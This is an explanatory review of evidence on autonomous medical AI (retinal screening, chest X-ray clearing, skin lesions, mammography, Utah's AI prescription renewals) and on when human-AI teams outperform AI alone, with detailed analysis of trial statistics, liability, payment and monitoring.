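Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care clinics in 2017. The staff who operated the system had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and specialist readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them. The readers had better images than the AI, which made the test demanding for the AI. The table covers the 852 participants with a complete reference grading.

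| AI's result | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or no retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Images not good enough | 10 | 23 |

The trial reported a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% interval 81.8 to 91.2) and a specificity of 90.7%, after correcting for its deliberate recruitment of some high-risk patients. Both figures exclude the 33 people whose images the AI couldn't read. If those people are counted as referrals, as they would be in a clinic, the system sent 32% of participants to a specialist and cleared 68%. About 4% of those it cleared had the disease.

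Another 40 people lacked a complete reference grading. If the AI had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. It did better on the most urgent cases, flagging 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight. When the researchers also identified such cases using scans that measure swelling in the retina, the AI had flagged 47 of 51.

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Both estimates were above these goals, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, and the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity under 75%. They also cite earlier studies in which eye doctors found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as judged by the same grading scale. No eye doctor examined the trial's patients for comparison, so the earlier studies are only weak evidence that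 the AI is better. IDx, the system's maker, paid for the trial, although a contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

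The authorisation covers one disease, and the system can miss others. Eleven participants had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system flagged only five. It wasn't designed to find glaucoma, but an eye doctor looking for retinopathy might have noticed the enlarged hollow.

### Later systems and use in clinics

The FDA cleared a second system, EyeArt, in 2020. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* gives its sensitivity as 96% and its specificity as 88%. These figures come from a different trial with different patients, so they don't show that EyeArt is the better system.

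The choice of reference standard can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of product does. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study that compared IDx-DR with three retinal specialists. The system's sensitivity was 91% when the specialists graded the photographs by one set of criteria and 68% when they used another. For sight-threatening disease it was 62% to 64%, compared with 97% in the American trial. A clinic that read only the American results could be too confident about the patients it sends home.

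The same review reports more encouraging results for NaIA-RD, a Spanish system tested in a before-and-after study of more than 42,000 patients. When used autonomously, it cut clinicians' workload by more than three quarters and missed no sight-threatening disease.

The main argument for these systems is access. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. An AI in the primary care clinic can test people who would never have made a separate appointment. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it.

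*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21. All 81 participants in the AI group completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of the 83 who were referred to an eye specialist in the usual way.

In the trial, 16 of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result (64%) then saw a specialist, compared with 22% of the control group. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 64% covers only people who had just learned that something might be wrong, while the 22% covers the whole control group. About a fifth of each whole group saw a specialist. The AI directed specialist visits to the people most likely to need them, without increasing the number of visits.

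People may also be more likely to act on a result they get the same day. In a Rwandan trial by Mathenge, Whitestone and colleagues (2022), everyone had their eyes photographed, and people who needed a referral either got their result immediately from an AI or waited days for one from a human grader. In the AI group, 51.5% went to the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% in the other group, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The benefit came from the AI's speed, so an equally fast human grader might have achieved the same.

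### Chest X-rays that the AI judges normal

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports only those it is highly confident are normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. Normal reports are nearly the same for every patient, while abnormal ones have to describe the finding, compare it with earlier images and suggest what to do next. If ChestLink wrongly suspects that an X-ray is abnormal, a radiologist reads it as before, so the mistake only means that no work is saved.

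In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on past X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists set the reference standard and judged 72% of the X-rays abnormal. ChestLink recognised 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%) and all but one of the 617 with critical findings. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%) as normal.

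In a 2024 study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner and colleagues tested another commercial AI at several thresholds on X-rays from 1,961 patients, 63% of whom had notable findings. The table scales both studies' results to 10,000 X-rays.

| System and sensitivity | Normal X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake | Left for radiologists |
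|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink, 99.1% | 785 | 65 | 9,150 |
| Second system, 99.9% | 913 | 6 | 9,081 |
| Second system, 99.0% | 1,754 | 63 | 8,183 |
| Second system, 98.0% | 1,963 | 126 | 7,911 |

Lowering the second system's sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 841 more normal X-rays and misses 57 more abnormal ones, or about 15 normal X-rays for each extra miss. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only about three normal X-rays for each extra miss, which doesn't seem worthwhile unless nearly all the extra misses are trivial.

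The 2023 study also checked the original reports, in which radiologists had mentioned an abnormality in only 72% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. ChestLink's 99.1% doesn't make it a better reader, because it reached that figure by also referring nearly three quarters of the normal X-rays to a radiologist, which a radiologist who has to write the final report can't do.

The 2024 study made a fairer comparison by setting the AI's threshold so that it missed as many abnormal X-rays as the original reports did. At that setting, 27 of the AI's misses were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. At the same sensitivity, the AI would have been more dangerous than the radiologists, and it is suitable for working alone only at a much more cautious threshold.

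At these hospitals, either system would have saved radiologists from reading about 9% to 21% of the X-rays. It would probably have saved a smaller share of their time, since normal images are quicker to read. The savings would be larger where more patients are healthy. If 80% of X-rays were normal and its accuracy stayed the same, ChestLink would clear 2,240 normal X-rays in every 10,000 and miss 18 abnormal ones.

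### Skin lesions and mammograms

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions. Hospitals can use it to decide which patients with suspected skin cancer don't need to see a dermatologist urgently. In 2025 it received European certification in class III, the highest risk class for medical devices. In May of that year the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technology, said the NHS could use DERM for three years while collecting more evidence. NICE thought autonomous use could roughly halve the number of urgent referrals reaching dermatologists. But it found little evidence on how well DERM works for people with black or brown skin. An average across all patients could hide a higher rate of missed cancers in this group, and without a reviewer there would be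 less chance of catching those cancers.

Screening programmes have been more cautious about letting AI clear mammograms alone. In *An Artificial Intelligence–based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer*, Lauritzen, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022) simulated this on the mammograms of 114,421 Danish women. The AI cleared the women with low scores, recalled those with the highest and left the rest to two radiologists. This would have cut the radiologists' reading by 63% and false alarms by a quarter. It would have found 779 cancers, compared with the 791 that radiologists had found.

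When the Copenhagen region introduced AI into its screening programme in 2021, it still had one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms. The workload fell by about a third, half as much as in the simulation. The Swedish trial described earlier also kept one radiologist for those mammograms. Neither the programme nor the trial shows how much that radiologist contributes. To find out, a programme could record which low-risk women the radiologist recalls and how many of them have cancer.

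### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI to renew a prescription. The company Doctronic runs the service under a state programme that suspends certain rules so that firms can test new technology. The Utah Department of Commerce calls the service the first state-approved programme of its kind in the United States (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

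Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or prescribe controlled drugs. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle, and the system checks a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the request to a doctor.

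The agreement removes the reviewer in three phases:

- A doctor checks each of the first 250 patients' renewals before it goes to the pharmacy.
- Doctors check the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases. It also reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the AI's recommendation 97% of the time. The AI did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these.

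By these figures, the second doctor agreed with the AI in about two thirds of the cases where the first had hesitated. If the second doctor was right, most of the first doctor's objections were unnecessary, like most of the judges' and recruiters' overrides in earlier sections. But the 97% is a generous measure, because nobody gave a second opinion on the 91% that the first doctor approved, so an error that both the AI and that doctor missed wouldn't show up. The doctors also worked for Doctronic. And asking for more information does little harm compared with renewing a dangerous prescription, so it may be worthwhile even if it is usually unnecessary.

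Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives more recent figures, which Doctronic reported to the state and journalists obtained. Between January and September the service received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That share is much lower than the earlier figure of 72%, perhaps because the earlier figure left out people who gave up or failed an identity check. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both doctors disagreed with the AI for safety reasons. If these 13 were among the renewals the AI completed, they made up at least 2% of them. Doctronic says that no patient has been harmed. The state is now checking the company's data with ten volunteer clinicians.

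None of these results shows how the AI performs without review. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors were still checking every renewal. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that Doctronic had to show consistent safety in each phase before starting the next.

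A more specific objection is that the AI may lack test results it needs. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require blood tests. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The AI can ask patients whether they have had the tests, but the Oxford study of people using chatbots showed that users often leave out important facts. A doctor who reviews only what the AI has gathered would lack the same information, so restoring the doctor's review wouldn't solve this problem, though access to the patient's records might.

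In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require such access. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists changes to the pilot that include stronger requirements on health records, an outside evaluation and the removal of one drug. It also mentions about 40 proposals for new pilots. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that by October the state had begun some of them, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) adds that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined.

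### Who is liable and who pays

When a doctor misreads a scan, the patient can sue the doctor, whose insurer pays. Many insurers won't extend that cover to software. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* quotes standard contract language that limits cover to readings a licensed physician has reviewed. Insurers worry that one faulty algorithm could harm many patients at once.

The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for wrong results by reimbursing clinics for the damages, provided they use the system exactly as its label requires. This gives clinics a strong reason to follow the label, because a clinic may have to pay the damages itself if it tests someone who has already been diagnosed with retinopathy. The arrangement is easier to offer for a system that tests for a single disease, because the company can estimate how often the system will be wrong. *Artificial intelligence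 in retinal care* calls the arrangement innovative but exceptional.

Responsibility is less clear in Utah. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance. But according to researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic, the company's terms of service capped damages, required individual arbitration and disclaimed any doctor-patient relationship. The state has also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. A patient with a complaint might therefore have to choose between the company, the doctor, the pharmacy and the state. According to Utah's slides, the terms have since changed to clarify liability, but the slides give no details.

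Insurers also pay differently when no doctor reads the image. American clinics have been able to bill for autonomous retinal analysis under its own code since 2021, and in 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older people, set a national rate of about $45 for the test itself. With an assistive tool, the insurer pays for the software on top of the doctor's time, so the tool has to improve results or save time to be worth the money.

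Medicare began paying for computer-aided detection, an earlier mammography tool, in 2001, and radiologists received $7 extra for each mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they used it on about 74% of American mammograms. According to Works in Progress, one large study found that clinics that adopted it performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. Payment can therefore spread a tool, including an autonomous one, long before anyone knows whether it helps.

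Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal. In its proposal to the state, it priced a video visit with one of its doctors at $39. A $4 fee can't pay for much of a doctor's time, so the price probably depends on ending routine review.

### How to monitor a system when nobody checks each case

Without a clinician's review, clinics also lose the easiest way to notice the AI's mistakes. Specialists soon discover false alarms because they see the patients whom the AI refers. Missed cases are much harder to find because those patients go home without seeing a specialist, a situation similar to the selective labels problem in bail decisions. Some missed cases are found later, at the next annual eye test or when symptoms appear, but by then the AI may have made the same mistake for months.

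The usual solution is for people to check a random sample of the cases the AI has cleared, but small samples reveal little about rare errors. If Doctronic's AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions in a month, 1% of them were unsafe, and doctors reviewed 100, there would be a 37% chance that the doctors found no unsafe renewals. When doctors find none in a sample of that size, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. A larger sample would help, as would concentrating on the riskiest medicines.

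Doctronic must also send the state monthly reports that include complaints, any harm it learns of and how often doctors agree with the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. The lack of reported incidents is reassuring only if someone would notice any harm and connect it to the renewal.

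Regulators differ in how they control autonomous systems:

- In the United States, Works in Progress explains, the maker of an assistive tool has to show that it matches products already on the market. An autonomous tool must also show that it will refuse images it can't handle. A company that retrains its model generally needs new clearance, unless the FDA has approved a plan for such changes in advance.
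- In the European Union, the rules for medical software depend on how much harm a wrong result could cause. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* puts the eye system in class IIa. ChestLink is in the stricter class IIb, and DERM is in class III. An outside body must assess the device in all three classes, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring it after sale. The EU's AI Act will add requirements such as risk management and human oversight.
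- In Great Britain, manufacturers have had stricter duties since June 2025 to collect safety data and report serious incidents. NICE's decision on DERM adds a time limit, so the NHS will have to look at the evidence again.

Doctronic's AI falls between the American states, which license doctors, and the FDA, which oversees medical devices. The company regards the AI as part of the practice of medicine, and its executives wouldn't tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. As a result, Doctronic's AI, which renews heart medicines, has faced less formal testing before launch than one that looks for a single eye disease.

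### Why these systems could do without a reviewer

The imaging systems have three things in common. Each is limited to a narrow question, such as whether a chest X-ray is normal. Each can refer doubtful cases to a specialist or radiologist with little extra work, because that person would otherwise have seen the patient or image. And their designers can choose a threshold that makes the more dangerous mistake rare, even if this means referring many healthy people. The Utah service can also refer doubtful cases easily, because Doctronic already employs doctors. But deciding whether to renew any of 190 medicines is a much broader question, and a cautious threshold can't make up for a missing blood test.

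The eye trial showed that IDx-DR met a fixed standard, and the Danish studies showed that an AI could safely take over part of a radiologist's list. None of the trials tested a human-AI team, and the reason for removing the reviewer was never that AI alone was more accurate than such a team.

Staff shortages and cost were more important. Many people with diabetes weren't having their eyes examined, so the realistic alternative to the AI was often no test. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. DERM is meant to reduce dermatologists' workload, and ChestLink is meant to save radiologists' time.

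This also helps explain why mammograms still have a human reader. An AI that misses 13% of retinopathy can still prevent blindness among people who would otherwise go untested. But many European screening programmes already have two people read each mammogram, and a programme that replaced both readers with an equally imperfect AI could miss cancers that it now finds.

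## Teams that did beat the AI alone

In several studies, human-AI teams did better than the AI alone. Often the people were already better than the AI, as with the bird images in the first section. It is harder for people to improve on an AI that is better than they are, but a few studies report that they can. These studies differ mainly in how they combined the person's judgment and the AI's into one answer.

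### Pooling separate diagnoses

In the largest of these studies, a formula combined diagnoses that doctors and language models had made separately. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an app on which doctors practise diagnosis. Doctors had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most likely diagnoses in each case. Software then matched different names for the same disease.

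The formula gives a diagnosis one point for each list that ranks it first, half a point for each that ranks it second, a third of a point for each that ranks it third, and so on. It multiplies these points by a weight based on how accurate the list's source was on a separate fifth of the cases. All doctors share one weight. In the invented example below, the weights are equal and the patient has a blood clot in the lung.

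| Member | First choice (1 point) | Second choice (½ point) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Pneumonia | Lung clot |
| Doctor B | Heart attack | Lung clot |
| Language model | Pleurisy | Lung clot |

The clot gets 1.5 points and every other diagnosis gets 1, so the group is right even though no member put the clot first. This happens because each member put a different wrong diagnosis first. If all three had put pneumonia first, it would have won by 3 points to 1.5.

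The formula also explains how one doctor can help a more accurate model. The doctor can change which of the model's choices ranks first, but can't move a choice from outside the model's list to the top. Suppose the model has a weight of 1 and the doctor 0.7. If the doctor's first choice isn't on the model's list, it gets 0.7 points and stays below the model's first choice, which has at least 1. If the doctor's first choice is the model's second, it gets 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 points and moves to the top, unless the doctor has also listed the model's first choice.

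Adding one doctor improved the results of every model, and of all five models combined. The gain was smallest for the best model. Zöller and colleagues plot the gains without stating their size in the text, but their counts of missed diagnoses give an upper limit. The best model failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% of cases, and the average doctor in 49%. When the best model missed it, a doctor had listed it 30% of the time. Adding a doctor could therefore supply the missing diagnosis in at most about 10% of all cases, raising the share with a correct diagnosis listed from 66% to at most about 76%.

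These figures also imply that the doctor and the best model both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their errors had been independent. Their errors therefore had a correlation of roughly 0.3, low enough that combining their diagnoses could improve accuracy. When both were wrong, a doctor and a model were also less likely than two models to name the same wrong disease.

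Results from larger groups are weaker evidence that people can improve a stronger AI. Five doctors together missed the correct diagnosis in 22% of cases, so by this measure they were already better than any single model. The cases may also exaggerate the benefit, because the app's editors choose them partly for their educational value and so probably leave out many routine ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they found as an upper limit for ordinary practice.

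In the chest X-ray experiment, too, a formula that combined the radiologists' opinions with the AI's did better than the AI alone, although the radiologists themselves did not.

### Learning when to hand over a case

Pooling requires a person's opinion on every case, while a system that learns to defer refers a case to a person only when the person is more likely to be right than the AI. Its developers start with past cases for which they know the AI's score, the decision a clinician made without the AI, and the true answer. They then compare the AI's accuracy with the clinicians' at each level of the AI's score, as in this invented set of 1,000 cases.

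| AI's estimate of the risk of disease | Cases | AI right | Clinicians right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 600 | 582 | 540 | AI |
| 20% to 60% | 250 | 175 | 205 | Clinicians |
| Over 60% | 150 | 138 | 132 | AI |
| All | 1,000 | 895 | 877 | – |

If each group of cases goes to either the AI or the clinicians, depending on which did better on that group, 925 of the 1,000 answers are right, more than either gets right alone. Nobody has to weigh one opinion against another. The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't rule out this result, because it concerns rules that have no record of who did better on which cases.

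But the division goes out of date when the AI improves. Suppose a new version gets 225 of the 250 uncertain cases right and does as well as before on the rest. It would score 94.5% alone, but a hospital that kept the old division would stay at 92.5%.

Researchers at Google published an early medical example, CoDoC, in 2023. It uses only the AI's score, not the image, to decide whether to rely on the AI or on clinicians. On past British mammograms, it would have reduced false alarms by 25% compared with the usual two readers and arbitration, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by two thirds. In tuberculosis screening, a more direct test of synergy, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% compared with both the AI alone and the clinicians for three of five commercial AI systems, at the same rate of missed cases. As with the allocation calculated from the chest X-ray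 experiment, clinicians might perform differently if they received only the harder cases.

*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which people judge only part of each case. The test used about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model rated ten aspects of each paper, such as its soundness, and a rule chose which aspects a human reviewer should also rate. In its simplest form, the rule favours aspects that strongly affect the final score and that remain uncertain after the AI's rating.

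Tan and colleagues predicted the final review scores about as well with 20% to 30% of the human ratings as with all of them, and much better than with the AI's ratings alone. But human reviewers had also given the final scores, so human ratings would help to predict those scores whether or not they improved the judgement of a paper.

### Separate roles for radiologists and AI

In 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the chest X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed that radiologists and AI should have separate roles instead of both interpreting every image. They described three arrangements:

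- The AI prepares the case, for instance by summarising the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- The radiologist interprets the image first, and the AI then drafts the report.
- The AI handles some cases and radiologists handle others.

The third has the most evidence behind it, including the chest X-ray allocation and the Danish mammography simulation.

However, this evidence is mainly about saving work, and the Danish simulation didn't compare the divided arrangement with the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* found weak evidence of more synergy in experiments that divided the work. The first two arrangements avoid two competing answers, but the radiologist still makes the diagnosis. If the AI reads images more accurately than the radiologist, a better summary or a faster report won't make the radiologist as accurate.

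### Radiologists advising the AI

In most medical studies, the AI advises and the doctor decides. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) tested this and the reverse, where the doctor advises and the AI decides. Doctors often inject patients with gadolinium, a contrast agent that makes some brain tumours light up on an MRI scan. The task was to predict, from scans taken without gadolinium, whether a tumour would light up.

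Eleven radiologists from London hospitals each read 100 cases, half of which had a tumour with the feature they were looking for. They read the scans alone and then, within the same week, with the prediction of an AI model trained on almost 10,000 patients. The researchers also tested the reverse arrangement, using a rule that adjusted the model's answer based on the radiologist's opinion and stated confidence. They tuned the rule on some cases and tested it on others. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

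| Who decides | Balanced accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 | 0.658 to 0.739 |
| Radiologist with the model's support | 0.743 | 0.711 to 0.775 |
| Model alone | 0.824 | 0.774 to 0.874 |
| Model with a radiologist's support | 0.841 | 0.791 to 0.891 |

The model's gain of 1.7 percentage points came from fewer false alarms. Specificity rose from 72.7% to 77.9%, while sensitivity fell from 92.0% to 91.0%.

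Ruffle and colleagues report no significance test for this gain. The overlapping intervals don't show whether it is significant, because the two scores come from the same cases. The model's intervals also look odd, because they extend exactly five points either side of the estimate for every measure, although sensitivity should be more precise than specificity here.

The 1.7-point gain is plausible but unproven. Over 1,100 readings, it amounts to about 19 extra correct answers. By a rough calculation, that would be statistically significant only if the radiologists' input changed fewer than about 90 of the model's answers. Several radiologists also read many of the same cases, so the 1,100 readings are weaker evidence than 1,100 separate cases would be.

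It is also unclear how the rule achieved this. The rule was meant to use the radiologist's opinion when the model was uncertain, but the paper reports that the model was maximally confident in all its wrong answers.

The gap of almost ten points between the two kinds of team is much more convincing. Both had a radiologist's opinion and the model's prediction, but the radiologists gave the model too little weight when they made the final decision. The rule had an advantage because the researchers tuned it on cases with known answers, while the radiologists never learned whether they had been right.

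Even if the gain is real, each extra correct answer would take about 45 minutes of the radiologists' time, based on their average of 46 seconds to read a case alone. They would need less time if they read only the cases in which their opinion could change the result.

### Quiz teams with two AIs

People can also beat the AI while making the final decision themselves. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Outside developers had built 16 AI agents from models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each team picked two agents to play with, knowing only their nicknames and their results in earlier rounds.

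On the questions that tested collaboration, the players first agreed on an answer among themselves. They then saw each agent's answer, confidence and explanation, and gave a final answer. The tournaments produced 1,440 such answers.

| Answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8 |
| One of the two agents, chosen at random | 59.4 |
| The better agent on each question, chosen with hindsight | 77.6 |
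| Team's final answer | 81.7 |

The third row is a demanding benchmark because it counts a question as correct if either agent got it right. A single agent could match it only by getting right every question that the other did. The teams beat it because the players sometimes knew an answer that both agents had missed, and occasionally worked out one that nobody had given at first.

Gor and colleagues tested the final answers for significance only against the players' first answers. The final answers led the better agent by 4.1 points, or about 59 correct answers. Even if the teams' and agents' errors overlapped as little as possible, a simple paired test would give a p-value of about 0.015. That test treats the answers as independent, but they weren't, because there were only nine teams and many of them faced the same questions. The real overlap in errors was probably large, though, which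 would make the result stronger.

It is less clear whether the teams beat the strongest agent. The 16 agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, so a team that copied the best one on every question might have come close to 81.7%.

When the players didn't know the answer themselves, they still picked out a correct AI answer 83% of the time. Choices based on the agents' stated confidence were right only slightly more than half the time, while those based on the players' own knowledge were right more than 90% of the time. A player who can't recall a name can probably still check a suggested one against the clues, whereas a radiologist who sees only "30%" on a screen has no comparable way to check it.

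In another part of the game, players and agents could interrupt a question to answer it, and wrong answers lost points. Teams could silence an agent to stop it from answering on its own. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more points by silencing agents than they would have by leaving them on.

Having two AI agents did not always help. When one agent gave the same wrong answer as the players and the other gave the right one, the players rejected the right answer in 20 of 31 cases. Stronger teams were especially likely to trust their first answer too much. The next section describes the same overconfidence among fact-checkers.

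The question writers tried to make the questions hard for both people and AI, but in different ways, so that each could make up for the other's weaknesses. This made synergy easier to achieve than it usually is, since a hospital, for example, can't choose its patients on that basis.

### Feedback on results

The quiz players learned how well their agents were doing as the tournament went on. When the two agents disagreed, the rate at which teams chose the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. This suggests that people can learn when to trust an AI, although some of the improvement may reflect easier questions, since each round had a different theme.

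The reanalysis of the 2024 meta-analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for the same effect across many experiments. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between the team's performance and that of the better of the human and the AI alone, with 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals).

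| Conditions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| With AI explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanation. When it did explain, teams did 0.60 better with feedback than without it (0 to 0.94). This makes sense because feedback shows people which kinds of explanation tend to accompany right answers. In the quiz, players favoured explanations that contained quotations, although quotations were a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

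The evidence is suggestive at best. Both estimates with feedback have intervals that include zero, so they don't establish synergy. The result for feedback with explanations comes from only 24 effect sizes. None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so those that offered it may have differed from the others in other ways. But the pattern persisted when the researchers adjusted for other features of the experiments, one at a time.

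Three of the studies had data on individual decisions over time. In these, participants learned to follow a better AI more closely when they had useful signals to learn from. This reduces the loss from discarding good advice, but copying the AI perfectly only matches its performance, so people who want to beat it also have to learn where it goes wrong.

Feedback is also hard to provide in many jobs where it would matter. A radiologist, for instance, may wait years to learn that a scan showed an early cancer. And feedback doesn't always work. The recruiters who practised with it still sometimes overrode a perfect AI.

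### What the successes have in common

In the pooled diagnoses, the CoDoC study and the quiz, people formed an opinion before they saw the AI's answer, or never saw it. This keeps the AI from influencing their first judgement, but it isn't enough for a team to beat the AI. The doctors in the nephrology trial also answered first and still finished well below GPT-5.

For the pooled diagnoses, the brain scans and CoDoC, a rule fitted to past results set how much the person's opinion counted. The quiz players decided for themselves, but they could check the answers against the clues and see how reliable each agent had been. In each case, something other than the person's confidence helped to identify the disagreements in which the person was right. Synergy requires this because the person has to be right in most of the disagreements they win.

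The AIs also made many mistakes that people could correct. The best language model in the pooled diagnoses left the right answer off its list in a third of cases, and a typical quiz agent got two in five questions wrong. Those language models are several generations old, and CoDoC worked with image classifiers from 2023 or earlier. The brain tumour model is more recent, but its team's gain over the AI alone was the only one that could easily be due to chance.

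A better model would leave doctors less to correct. If it failed to list the right diagnosis in 10% of cases instead of 34%, and doctors could still supply 30% of the missing diagnoses, the most they could add would fall from about 10 percentage points to 3. They would probably supply less than 30%, since the cases a better model misses are likely to be harder for doctors too.

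## How the value of human input changes as AI improves

Measuring how a person's contribution changes requires studying the same task with successively better AI. The pooled studies didn't do this, but such evidence exists for fact-checking, office work, chess and forecasting.

### Which statements people should check

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked American adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. About 65% were true. Participants could search the internet and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, gave a calibrated probability that each statement was true. It would have been right 73.3% of the time alone.

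The method relies on one quantity, V(x), the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing the AI's estimate x of the probability that the answer is "true". If x is 90%, answering "true" is right 90% of the time, and if x is 20%, answering "false" is right 80% of the time, so the AI's own accuracy is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide alone when V(x) is below that accuracy, because a person would make the answer worse on average, and a person should decide when V(x) is above it.

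To estimate V(x), the researchers had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements with the AI's probability on the screen. When that probability was 50%, the AI did no better than chance, but people were right 62% of the time. People did better than the AI when its probability was between about 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so people scored 73.5% overall, almost the same as the AI alone.

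In a second stage, about 2,000 new participants tested several ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 68.9 |
| People, shown the AI's probability | 72.3 |
| AI alone | 73.3 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people shown its probability | 74.9 |

The best arrangement beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points, a statistically significant gain, so human input still helped. But showing people the AI's probability on the cases they received added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all of the benefit came from giving each case to whoever was more likely to get it right. This selective automation also cut the average time people spent per statement, across all statements, to 20 seconds, from about 45 seconds when they judged everything with the AI's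 help.

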